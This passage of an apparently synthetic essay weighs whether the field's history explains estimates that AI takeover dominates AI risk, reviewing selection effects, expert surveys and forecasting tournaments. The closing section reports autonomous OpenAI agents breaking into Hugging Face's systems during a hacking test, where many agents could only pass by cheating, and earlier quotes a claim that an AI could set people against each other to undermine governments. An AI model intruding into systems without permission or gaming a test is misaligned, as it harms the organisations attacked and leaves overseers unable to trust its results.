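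Other possible reasons for this growth have less to do with evidence. The 2023 boardroom fight at OpenAI made a struggle for control of powerful AI easy to picture, even for people who already knew such struggles were likely. American politics became more divided, and many people in the field began to fear for democracy. It is also easier to form alliances around a danger that most of the public already believes in. One longtermist who now takes power concentration more seriously is nervous that this is partly deference to the prevailing mood. An origin story about these people would be at least as easy to write as the one about Yudkowsky's readers, and they have already given parts of it themselves.

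Suppose the owner of the damp wall also calls a plumber, who checks the pipes, never goes up the ladder, and puts 70% of the blame on a leak. If she learns only about the roofer's habits, she will probably side with the plumber, even though the plumber made the same mistake. A critic who investigates only the history of the takeover estimates can go wrong in the same way. The person from the beginning put 10% on takeover, 3% on power concentration and 2% on misuse, so takeover makes up 67% of the total. If the critic somehow establishes that the founders' influence doubled the takeover figure, correcting it to 5% lowers takeover's share to 50%. But if recent politics also doubled the power concentration figure, correcting both gives takeover 5 points out of 8.5, or about 59%. The critic who corrected only the takeover figure would then have moved its share about twice as far as it should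 have gone.

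## Relying on other people's estimates or on their arguments

The owner of the damp wall had to care about the roofer's habits because she couldn't judge the roof herself. If she had been an experienced builder, she could have checked the tiles and pipes herself, and learning that this roofer always blames the roof would have mattered very little.

People who use estimates of AI risk differ in the same way. A government adviser with one free afternoon may copy the median answer from a survey of experts, while a researcher may have spent years on the arguments without ever looking at a survey. If the founders' worries shaped the field's estimates, that is a much bigger problem for the adviser than for the researcher.

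### The stuck gauge

White compares debunking to learning that a gas gauge is stuck. A driver believes her tank is half full because the needle points to the halfway mark, but then she learns that the needle is jammed. It would point there even if the tank were empty, so its position is no longer evidence about the fuel. She needs some other way to find out how much she has, such as remembering when she last filled up.

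Suppose something in a researcher's past fixed her opinion at "takeover is the largest danger", and she would have held it whatever the facts were. Her opinion is then like a gauge of this kind, and nobody can learn anything about the danger from the fact that she holds it. White replies that people don't normally treat their own believing as evidence. The researcher doesn't think "I believe that takeover is the largest danger, and I'm usually right, so it probably is." She thinks about how developers train AI systems and what those systems might do. If her believing turns out to be worthless as evidence, she still has all the evidence she was using.

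The adviser's only reason for his estimate is that experts hold it, so he hopes their survey answers depend on the facts. If the story about the estimates' origins is true, many of those answers would be the same whatever the facts were, and he has to discount most of his evidence. To cast doubt on the estimate of the researcher, who relies on the arguments themselves, a critic has to show that she judged them badly or that the ones she came across were a biased selection.

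Most people are somewhere between these two. A researcher may know a lot about training AI systems but rely on a colleague's judgment that a corporate coup would need too many accomplices to work. On that point she is in the adviser's position, even if she thinks of the final estimate as her own. An estimate of takeover's share is more likely to rely partly on other people's judgments than an estimate of takeover's probability is, because the share also depends on how soldiers, companies and governments behave.

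People also often treat their own belief as evidence when they have forgotten their reasons for it. Someone may have worked out in 2021 that takeover makes up 60% of the risk, and have since forgotten how. When a journalist asks, she repeats the figure because she remembers reaching it and trusts her former self. She is now relying on the estimate without remembering the reasoning behind it, so how she reached it matters as much to her as it would to a stranger relying on it.

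### A party for believers

In White's party case, the host admits only people who believe some claim p, so everyone at the party believes it. The host's policy explains why everyone there believes p, but not why any particular guest does. Each guest believed p before arriving, perhaps because she had studied the evidence. The policy would produce the same agreement whether all the guests had excellent reasons for believing p or none did.

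Hearing about the policy gives Maria no new reason to doubt her evidence. But if she was reassured that forty other guests agreed with her, she should no longer be, because nobody who disagreed could have got in.

AI safety has no host at the door, but people who fear takeover are much more likely to look for a job there. Suppose 1,000 people understand AI equally well. Each thinks about it alone, and 300 of them put 60% of AI risk on takeover, while the other 700 put 30% on it. If 80% of the first group and 10% of the second go to work in AI safety, the field has 240 people whose answer is 60% and 70 whose answer is 30%. A survey of the field would report a median of 60%, although the median for the whole thousand is 30%. Nobody has changed their mind, and nobody needs to have read a word of Yudkowsky. The adviser who copies the 60% as the opinion of people who understand AI has made a mistake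 that none of the thousand made. (In real life, people who join the field may also understand the subject better than those who don't, and the field's median could then be the better guide.)

This counts against part of the origin story. If people already feared takeover when they joined the field, they didn't get that fear from its founders, who gave them a place to work. The founders' concerns would still explain why the *field's* median is high, but a critic who claims Maria inherited her opinion needs evidence about Maria. The adviser doesn't need to know which explanation is right. Whether the field converted its members or attracted people who already agreed, their agreement is weaker evidence than he thought.

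Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, wrote in 2023 about why high estimates of AI risk made him uneasy. He had noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the field is based, often become more worried about AI. He argued that taking people away from their usual surroundings makes them more open to unusual beliefs, whether or not the beliefs are true.

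Bensinger replied that AI takeover sounds so much like science fiction that most people need time, concrete scenarios and the company of others before they can take it seriously enough to judge it. On both accounts, newcomers would become more worried. To choose between the accounts, we would want to know whether newcomers also get better at making predictions that can be checked, such as the results of experiments on AI systems.

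### Arguments that nobody develops

A researcher who ignores surveys and reads only arguments is safe from the adviser's mistake. Sempere's main worry is one that affects her too.

Sempere objected to estimates such as an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2070; his own estimate was around 10%. He observed that a small, intelligent community had spent a long time producing convincing arguments that AI is dangerous, and that no community had put the same effort into finding counterarguments.

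People who find the case for AI risk absurd usually go back to their own work instead of refuting it. A neuroscientist might doubt that larger models will ever match a brain, or an engineer might find progress in AI slow. If either of them wrote down an objection, it would probably be weak, and someone who works on AI risk would have a good answer ready. But it would be weak partly because its author had spent only an afternoon on it. After several years of full-time work, it might be as strong as the arguments for AI risk.

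One of Sempere's fellow forecasters compared this with Christian apologetics. Far more people argue for Christianity full time than against it, so the case for it is likely to look stronger than it is, even to a fair-minded reader. In the forecaster's other example, the better-prepared side was right. Defenders of evolution had assembled large collections of answers to creationists. So a one-sided collection of arguments undercuts the claim that anyone who looks at the merits will see which side is stronger, though it doesn't show that a view is false.

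A juror could weigh every piece of evidence she was shown perfectly and still convict an innocent man, if the prosecution had ten detectives and the defence had none. Perhaps a shopkeeper saw him across town at the time of the crime, and nobody went to ask. To find the mistake, the juror has to consider who gathered the evidence, because there is no error in her own reasoning.

How much this matters depends on the kind of argument. Sempere said that a mathematical proof, an experiment or a very compelling argument would still change his mind, but that weak or fuzzy arguments would sway him much less. This seems right. If a proof is correct, no undiscovered argument can outweigh it, so it doesn't matter who looked for it. An analogy between AI systems and human evolution only makes a conclusion somewhat more likely, and a few analogies pointing the other way could cancel it, so it matters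 whether anybody has looked for them.

### Leaving at different steps

*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) shares on the discussion site LessWrong an argument by the economist Philip Trammell about how such a process looks from the inside. Someone hears an unusual claim, such as "AI safety research is the best use of charitable money" or "Sikhism is true", and listens to a first round of arguments. How compelling an argument seems to her is its true strength plus a random error, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. She leaves if the arguments don't seem compelling enough. Otherwise, she raises her remaining objections and hears a second round of arguments in reply, and so on. After a few rounds, most of the people still listening are believers, because the others have left.

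The effect is stronger when the case is a long chain of plausible-sounding steps. Suppose 10,000 people start listening to a five-step case, and anyone who rejects a step leaves. The table compares a weaker case, in which 80% of those who hear each step accept it, with a stronger one, in which 90% do.

| | Weaker case | Stronger case |
|---|---|---|
| Hear step 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Hear step 2 | 8,000 | 9,000 |
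| Hear step 3 | 6,400 | 8,100 |
| Hear step 4 | 5,120 | 7,290 |
| Hear step 5 | 4,096 | 6,561 |
| Accept all five | 3,277 | 5,905 |

In the weaker case, only a third of the people who start the argument end up convinced. But 80% of those who hear the last step are convinced, so a believer can truthfully tell a newcomer that most people who have heard the whole argument accept it.

The believer can also answer each sceptic separately. The 6,723 people who leave do so at five different steps, and four out of five people who hear any given step accept it. Each sceptic therefore seems to have an odd objection that most other people have dismissed. Sempere had heard confident pessimists describe newcomers this way, as people who each have their own special reason for rejecting the argument and can be persuaded one at a time.

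In the two columns, the figures for the two cases are close among people who reach the last step (80% and 90%) but further apart among everyone who started (33% and 59%). An observer trying to judge how good a case is would therefore learn more from what happened to everyone who started, and most from a group chosen at random and paid to hear the whole case. Trammell thinks most people in such a group would not be persuaded.

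Charlie Steiner, replying to Noosphere89, doubted that people hear arguments in order and stop at the first bad one. He suggested that they may read a bit of everything and eventually get fed up with the whole subject. He didn't think this would change the result much, since people who get fed up still leave.

Another commentator, 1a3orn, pointed out that a *bad* early step can protect the later ones from criticism. If only 20% of people accept the first step of the weaker case, 2,000 hear the second and 1,024 hear the fifth. About 205 people then object to the fifth step, down from 819. 1a3orn compared this to fraudulent emails that open with an unbelievable story, which drives away careful readers and leaves the gullible ones. The same filtering can happen with a set of beliefs without anyone planning it.

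For many people, the case for AI takeover began with the claim that machines would one day outthink us. Twenty years ago that claim was enough to make most academics stop listening, but it is much easier to accept now. If 1a3orn is right, more people should therefore be objecting to the later steps than before, including people who know a lot about companies, armies and governments. If the later steps withstand those objections, that will be better evidence for them than the agreement of people who were willing to listen in 2005.

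Noosphere89 adds that ability makes this kind of selection harder to detect. In the most theoretical sciences, a few people see things well before everyone else does. A small group with an extreme view may consist of such people, or just of those who stayed after everyone else left, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which. Noosphere89 concludes that people can get only limited evidence from arguments. That is too pessimistic as a general rule, since it would apply to every difficult subject, but it is a fair warning to someone who has read only one side.

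### How much bad criticism shows

Raemon, a LessWrong member, gave Noosphere89 a reason to trust the case for AI risk more. Raemon had hesitated to accept the case at first, because clever people can make a complicated argument sound convincing even when it is wrong. Over about four years, Raemon read replies from critics, including the economist Robin Hanson, and felt that these critics didn't understand or address the main points.

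One sceptic about AI catastrophe uses an analogy to explain why so many critics might write badly even if they were right. Two polite missionaries with good brochures visit a man who has never thought about God. He decides to hear the other side and waits for atheists to knock, but none come, because people who don't believe in God seldom feel a duty to go door to door saying so. He looks for atheists online, finds rude jokes, and concludes that the missionaries must be right.

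Someone who thinks AI may kill everybody has very good reason to write careful articles and raise money, while someone who thinks the danger is tiny has reason to work on something else. The sceptics who do write are often angry, politically opposed to the field or amused by it, which makes their articles worse. The sceptic who makes this argument admits to writing partly from annoyance and partly for fun.

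The more worried side can be right. People who thought chemicals in spray cans were destroying the ozone layer cared more about the issue than people who didn't, and they were correct. A strong interest on the less worried side can also close the gap in effort, as when fossil fuel companies paid for arguments against climate science. But when one side is paid to write and the other writes in its spare time, a reader can't judge a view by comparing the average quality of the two sides' articles.

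Raemon's evidence is a little better than that, because it includes critics who had put real effort into the subject. Lack of time can't explain why someone who has argued about AI for years still misses the main point. Noosphere89 accepted that this is some evidence. Raemon has since found some critics who do address most of the real points. None of them made the danger seem small, but a few suggested different ways to look at the problem that might change what people should do about it. Such criticism is useful for judging takeover's *share* of the risk, since a person can think AI is extremely dangerous and still believe the field is focused on the wrong danger.

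### Bensinger's replies

Bensinger thought that the selection of arguments had a real but minor effect. He pointed out that we would also expect to see many arguments for AI risk if the arguments were right and people had spread them for that reason. It is easier to find arguments that the earth is round than that it is flat, and nobody takes this as a sign of bias. So the number of arguments doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. It also doesn't show that the conclusion is true, because religious apologists and biologists have both produced many arguments for their views.

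Bensinger also argued that anyone who alleges bias needs to explain how it arose, not just count how often an organisation has argued for something. A critic who only counts will suspect a sincere pessimist of hiding reasons for hope if he publishes mostly reasons for pessimism, and will decide that he can't be very pessimistic if he publishes equal numbers of both. Bensinger had published a list of reasons why he wasn't *more* pessimistic, and he offered it as some evidence that he wasn't hiding reasons for hope.

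Sempere answered that he wasn't accusing anyone of hiding things. Medieval scholars produced a great many proofs of God without any conspiracy. Each author can be honest while the whole collection is one-sided, because of who bothered to write. So Sempere did have a model, and Trammell's account describes it in detail, but it doesn't measure how strong the effect is. That would require finding out how many people heard the case and left, at which step they left, and how good their objections might have become.

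In Bensinger's own model, there may well have been more effort to argue *against* the risk than for it, because far more people work in machine learning than on AI risk, and they would rather not think that their work is dangerous. But he added that this effort was shallower, since people look for different arguments when they want to win a casual conversation at work than when they study a question full time. Sempere could accept all of this. If a thousand engineers each spend an hour on AI risk, most of them will think of the same few objections, and none will get as far as one person who spends a thousand hours on it.

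Bensinger's most important reply is that people can look at the arguments for themselves. Every popular claim has passed through some selection. People probably assert twelve-syllable sentences slightly less often than eleven-syllable ones, but anyone can still work out whether the longer ones are true. When people have argued about a question for decades, selection usually means that a reader has to spend a few more minutes searching for the other side's best points. Even if people had put ten times as much effort into finding reasons to worry as into finding reasons to relax, the imbalance would matter much less by the thousandth argument than by the tenth, because people would already have found the important considerations.

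Someone in a related discussion on LessWrong made a similar distinction between insiders and outsiders. If you have examined your opponents' arguments and found what is wrong with them, their disagreement alone should hardly affect you any more. An outsider who can't follow the arguments may reasonably stay less certain than you are, and neither of you has to adopt the other's estimate. This fits White's point about the gauge, but it assumes that you examined the arguments well, and evidence like Cohen's casts doubt on that.

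Bensinger is right that Sempere's argument can't replace reading the case for AI risk and doesn't yield a specific lower estimate. If a reader seriously searches for a flaw in a strong argument for expecting a takeover and finds none, she can't dismiss it by describing the people who wrote it. But as Sempere points out, careful reading doesn't fully protect her from error, because she can only examine objections that somebody has made. How many good objections are missing depends on how hard people have looked for them, and they have looked much harder in some places than in others.

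### Where people have searched

Bensinger's confidence is fairly reasonable on the question of whether misaligned AI could take control. People have argued about this since before 2010, and some, like Garfinkel, have had paid time to look for faults in the case. A new objection could still be important, but a reader would be unwise to count on one.

To estimate takeover's share of the risk, the reader also needs good arguments about power concentration. So few people study power concentration that the next argument about it is probably closer to the tenth than to the thousandth. Bensinger's reply therefore supports an estimate of takeover's probability much better than an estimate of its share.

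The people who left would also have affected the estimates in different ways. If a sceptic who thinks AI will never be powerful enough to endanger anyone had stayed and won the argument, every AI risk would have looked smaller, and takeover's share of the total might not have changed. A scholar of dictatorship who expected rulers to use AI against their own citizens would have changed that share. Nobody would have called her a sceptic about AI, but she had little reason to work through a five-step argument about misaligned machines, and may have gone back to studying dictators without hearing that the field existed. Davidson and Hadshar now do some of the work she might have done.

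It is hard to know whether her work would have made human power grabs look more or less likely. So a researcher who assigns 60% of the risk to takeover should be less sure of that figure, but she can't work out from this alone how much to change it.

More study won't necessarily remove the problem. If only people who already fear human power grabs study them, they will develop the arguments for that danger as one-sidedly as others developed the arguments for AI takeover. Power concentration's share would probably rise, but partly because more worried people were studying it. An institute that wanted a better estimate could pay some of its staff to look for weaknesses in the arguments for both dangers, and include a few people who find neither very frightening.

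## Agreement from people outside the founding community

An institute that paid people to attack both sets of arguments would need years to get results. Asking people who never belonged to the field is quicker. If they also think takeover is the largest danger from AI, the founders' worries can't fully explain that view.

The owner of the damp wall could call in a plumber. Suppose he blames the roof, even though a leaking pipe would have brought him work. His opinion is good evidence only if he inspected the wall himself instead of repeating what the roofer told him, and if he could have given a different answer, which he couldn't if he blames the roof in every house he visits. The owner must also have asked him what is causing the damp. If she only asked whether the wall was damp, his "yes" tells her nothing about the roof.

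Agreement from outsiders can answer the objection to how much weight takeover is given if they reached their view by a different route from the founders, could have reached another view, and gave an opinion on how the risk divides between causes. Many outsiders have said that AI is dangerous, but far fewer have said which danger is the largest.

### Whether it helps to have changed your mind

"You just believe that because you were raised to" is a poor objection to someone who was raised to believe the opposite. DiPaolo (2020) calls pointing this out the "conversion defense", and accepts that it protects a certain kind of convert if the objection is only about where a belief came from. For example, a woman who grew up among creationists and now accepts evolution didn't get that belief from her parents.

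But the objection is often a complaint that someone is closed-minded, and DiPaolo thinks the convert may be worse off in this respect. Psychologists have documented *moral self-licensing*, in which people who have done something good feel freer to behave badly afterwards. Similarly, a convert may feel that changing her mind once proved she is open-minded, and then stop listening to objections.

People can also convert for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The woman may have accepted evolution because she studied fossils, or because she wanted to please a biologist she loved. Her upbringing doesn't explain her belief in either case, but only studying fossils would give us a reason to trust it. Yudkowsky, who grew up loving technology and expected a superintelligent machine to be moral, is also a convert. If conversion alone made someone an independent source, he would be an independent source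 for his own theory.

The public may also hear about only some of the researchers who change their minds. Suppose 100 AI researchers change their minds in a year, and 50 become worried while 50 stop worrying. If the newly worried give speeches and the others say nothing publicly, people who follow the news will think all the changes were toward worry.

### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the early work on the neural networks behind today's AI. After decades of making these systems more capable, both began to warn the public about catastrophe in 2023. Hinton left Google that year so he could speak freely, and said he had previously thought machines smarter than people were a long way off. Neither man owed his career to Bostrom or Yudkowsky, and both had reason to hope their life's work was harmless.

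Hinton and Bengio could clearly have reached another view, because a colleague with a very similar background did. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that LeCun believes the probability of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero. Anyone who cites Hinton's and Bengio's views as evidence should therefore cite LeCun's as well.

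It is harder to say how independent their reasons are. Hinton has given two main ones. The first is that many copies of a digital system can learn different things and then share what they have learned, which brains can't do. This comes from his own research and is a reason to expect very powerful AI. But such AI would also be useful to a dictator or a terrorist, so the argument supports higher estimates of every AI risk without increasing takeover's share of the total. The second reason is that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to get more control. That does increase takeover's share. Hinton could have thought of it himself, since it isn't complicated, but it is also one of the central arguments of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so his agreement on this point may not be independent.

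Hinton and Bengio do not divide the risk numerically in their best-known statements. In his 2024 Nobel banquet speech, Hinton listed surveillance by authoritarian governments, cybercrime, new viruses and autonomous weapons as short-term risks. He used the word "existential" only for the longer-term threat from digital beings more intelligent than us. This suggests that he would attribute most of the risk of *permanent* disaster to takeover, but that is an inference from how he arranged a short speech. Bengio has warned about both AI systems that escape control and people who use AI to concentrate power. The International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, sorts risks into kinds but does not give each a share of the total.

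Hinton now works closely with people from the field. The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* describes an annual series in which he introduces leading AI safety researchers to the public. Shivaune Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports that he and that year's lecturer both warned that little time is left to solve alignment. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would have been in 2023, because by 2026 each had had plenty of opportunity to influence the other.

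### Christiano, an insider

The lecturer was Paul Christiano, who wrote the 2019 essay behind two of the scenarios in the 2020 survey. He led alignment research at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center and was head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He began the lectures by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible, and that he hopes governments will slow development down. A few days later, he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%.

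By takeover, Christiano means that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" and that nobody who wanted to stop them could do so. This is close to the usual definition. His figures are probabilities, not shares of the total risk. But if takeover, misuse and power concentration are mutually exclusive, their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, so takeover's share of the risk is at least as large as its probability. Someone who gives takeover a 50% chance must therefore give it at least half of the risk, while a 10% chance guarantees it only a tenth. So Christiano's estimate for the next three years if nobody slows AI down is takeover-weighted, whatever he thinks about coups.

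His opinion can't serve as an outside check on the field, because he helped shape it. But he knows a great deal about how developers train AI systems, and he told his audience that the past three to six months had been extremely alarming, so his estimate reflects recent events. It is more useful to ask which events he meant and judge whether they are alarming than to count his opinion as one more vote.

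Christiano also gave a reason why people might disagree about the cause of a disaster even while it was happening. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports Christiano saying that an AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. An ordinary person might then be unable to tell whether the AI, a government abusing AI or a technology company was responsible. Similarly, Davidson's president, who seizes power with the help of secretly misaligned systems, would look like an ordinary dictator until the last day.

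### Knowing the vocabulary

Journalists choose a small number of well-known people to quote, while a survey can reach people who would never give a lecture. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 replies. About two thirds came from academics, a sixth from people in industry and fewer than a tenth from safety researchers.

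Of these respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Because these add up to 120%, at least about a fifth must have agreed with both, so not all of the 77% endorsed the field's estimates. Someone can consistently think that a danger deserves attention and that other people exaggerate it.

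Two other figures are more favorable to the field. About half of respondents (51%) agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives towards self-preservation and control, but only 21% said they knew at least a fair amount about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that such drives help with almost any goal. Many of those who agreed must therefore have accepted the idea without studying the field's literature. They may have worked it out for themselves or got it from films such as *The Terminator*.

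Field also found that the people least familiar with safety concepts tended to be the least concerned, and suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The reported correlations are modest. The strongest is −0.30, between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, which means that familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in that belief. Familiarity with the same concept had almost no correlation (0.09) with thinking that researchers should be concerned.

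Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because people who know a field's vocabulary can be more likely to believe its claims whether or not those claims are true. People who know the names of the star signs, for example, are probably more likely than average to believe in astrology. One of the four safety concepts in the survey was coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, and the survey's definition of artificial general intelligence came from Bensinger at MIRI. So a high score reflects both understanding of the problem and familiarity with the founders' writing. An expert could understand why a machine might resist being switched off and still score zero because they didn't know the terms.

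To separate knowledge from exposure, we would want to give people the arguments at random, which Field did on a small scale. Each participant read one of four texts: a warning about AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an essay by Bill Joy on the dangers of several technologies, an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or a news article that didn't mention catastrophe. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, so the study could have detected only a large effect. Reading a few pages apparently doesn't change many experts' minds, though working among worried colleagues for several years might.

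Nine out of ten people who received the email didn't reply, and the ones who did may have been more interested in AI safety. If people who thought researchers should be concerned were three times as likely to answer as everyone else, the 77% among respondents would correspond to only about 53% of the people Field emailed. If sceptics were more likely to answer, perhaps because the subject annoys them, the true figure would be higher than 77%.

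None of the survey's nine statements compared takeover with human misuse. A few respondents made the comparison themselves when they described the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk. One wrote that unethical corporations were a more pressing danger than an evil AI. Another thought that people expect a rogue AI and overlook slow damage to society from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. Two comments are too few to support an estimate, but they show how differently some experts might have answered if asked what share of the risk comes from takeover and what share from misuse.

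### Forecasters paid to hear the case

Trammell imagined choosing people at random and paying them to hear the whole case for AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, did something similar in 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records at predicting events over a year or two. They spent months exchanging arguments, with rewards for persuading each other. At the end, the median superforecaster still gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it about 3%.

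The Institute then recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't, and asked them to find out why they disagreed. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.1%. Neither group had moved far. By then the sceptics must have known the arguments, so unfamiliarity can't explain why these sceptics' estimate was still low.

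Superforecasters are in some ways the best outsiders available. They earned their reputation by forecasting events such as elections and wars, so it is hard to argue that they became superforecasters because they had read Bostrom. But nobody has a track record of predicting what will happen by 2100, and both studies took place before the much more capable AI systems of 2025 and 2026. Both studies also measured the size of the risk, so a superforecaster who put the chance of extinction at 0.38% might still have attributed nearly all of it to takeover.

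A newer survey does report a share, but it is AI's share of all catastrophic risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from May and June 2026 for its regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. They estimated the chance that a catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gave a 10% chance of such a catastrophe caused by AI and a 15% chance of one from any cause. The Institute also calculated AI's share of the risk from each person's own figures, and the median among experts was about two thirds if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

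The panel's two-thirds figure is AI's share of all catastrophic risk. Readers could easily mistake it for takeover's share of AI risk, particularly because the person described at the start of this report also arrived at two thirds, by putting 10% on takeover out of a total of 15% for AI catastrophe. An expert on this panel could attribute two thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI because she expects terrorists to use it to design viruses.

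The panel did discuss causes of smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Respondents most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. These answers don't show what respondents would expect to kill 800 million people, since the most common causes may differ for disasters of that size.

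The median expert also gave about a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. The same group gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050. These forecasts don't show that human power grabs are five times as likely as AI takeover, because democracies can fail without AI, an authoritarian government can later fall, and a takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity.

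A survey's wording can mislead the people who run it as well as those who read the results. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to predict which description of AI progress other panellists would later choose, then reported the answers as if they were probabilities of that progress. After a critic objected, the Institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

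### Panels that compare the causes

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a large study from late 2025, comes closest to a division by cause. It asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer, see a summary of everyone's anonymous answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each risk, the experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe within five years, both if governments and companies carry on as they are and if they take sensible, affordable precautions.

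| Risk | No new precautions | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

On these figures, the experts did not regard misalignment as the largest danger. Its share of the total risk depends on how we divide the first row, "dangerous capabilities", which the experts weren't asked to do. That row covers AIs that can deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from malicious users, misaligned systems or accidents. If the last three rows were separate risks and covered everything, misalignment's share would be about 30% without precautions and 28% with them. If we include the first row and assign all of it to misalignment, the share without precautions rises to about 50%. If we assign all of it to misuse, the share falls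 to about 22%.

The figures are unsuitable for calculating shares for other reasons too. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, and a loss of that size is far less serious than losing control of the future. "Power centralisation" includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert could rate it highly because she expects AI to make rich companies richer. The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the group of raters differs from row to row. Saeri and colleagues' margins of error are also wide enough to cover most of the gaps between the rows. The range for power centralisation, for example, is 12.1% to 24.8%.

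On one question, all the experts saw the whole list, and each chose the three risks that concerned them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. Misalignment wasn't among the top five. This is evidence that a broad group of AI experts doesn't automatically rank takeover first, although many may think it is more than five years away.

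Some of the panel came from inside the field. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists risk managers from large companies and academics from many universities, along with specialists from the British and Korean AI Safety Institutes. Many of the study's co-authors took part as experts, and one co-author is a MIRI researcher. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' recommendations, and 20% of them completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. Participants also saw each other's answers between rounds, so their final agreement is weaker evidence than 272 separate opinions would be.

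People in national security are further from the founders. Between April and July 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 practitioners, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. Misuse by adversaries was among the top three threats from advanced AI to American security for 72% of them. Disinformation came second with 51%, and 39% chose people gradually ceding decisions to AI systems.

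The same people's median estimate was a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, though the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. So a group can think loss of control quite likely and still name misuse as the top threat. The two questions don't quite match, because an AI could briefly operate outside human control without taking over the world, and a threat to one country needn't be a global catastrophe.

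These practitioners' views have origins too. They have spent their careers thinking about hostile governments, so it isn't surprising that they put hostile governments first, and this background could have pushed them towards emphasising misuse. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the survey, and staff of the Forecasting Research Institute helped to write it. The choice of questions could have made respondents think harder about losing control of AI.

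### A question nobody has asked them

Almost all of this evidence is about the level of risk. It partly answers the charge, because people from several backgrounds think that AI could cause a catastrophe and that humans could lose control of it. Outsiders have given only rankings and overlapping ratings on takeover's share of the risk, and these put human misuse slightly ahead. None of these studies asked people outside the field to divide the risk of AI catastrophe among takeover, power concentration and misuse.

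Asking them would take little effort, but the list of options would have to be chosen carefully. Someone who spread the probability evenly across the options would have given misalignment 50% in the 2020 survey, but only about 4% in the Delphi study, where only one of the 24 risks mentions misalignment by name.

A survey could measure this effect by giving half the respondents a list with three kinds of takeover and one kind of human power grab, and the other half a list with one kind of takeover and three kinds of human power grab. If the first group gave takeover 60% and the second gave it 30%, respondents would mostly be reacting to the list. If both groups gave it about 60%, and they included people who study coups as well as people who build AI, it would be much harder for critics to attribute the estimate to the founders' influence.

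## Evidence from how AI systems behave

Surveys collect people's opinions about AI takeover, but people can also look directly at how AI systems behave. In 2026, AI systems made by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into computers they had no permission to enter. These break-ins happened regardless of how much Bostrom and Yudkowsky may have shaped people's estimates.

Outsiders were the first to notice one of these break-ins. In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, found an intruder in its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), "an autonomous AI agent system" had carried out the whole attack. OpenAI later announced that the agents were its own. Hugging Face's staff were trying to protect their servers, and they would have noticed the intruder even if nobody had written about AI takeover.

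The field's history can still affect how people describe such an event. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with the help of Ryan Greenblatt, who had earlier guessed how many people a takeover would kill. The investigators asked whether the agents had hidden their actions or worked together, which are natural questions for anyone who fears a takeover. A historian of coups might have asked who inside OpenAI could have used the same agents to attack a rival.

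Even when everyone agrees about what happened, an event supports a claim only if it is more probable when the claim is true than when the claim is false. The *likelihood ratio* is the first probability divided by the second. If the ratio is close to one, the event is very weak evidence for or against the claim, however alarming it was.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could hack. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specific weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The test's designers estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the programs, which means many agents could pass only by cheating.

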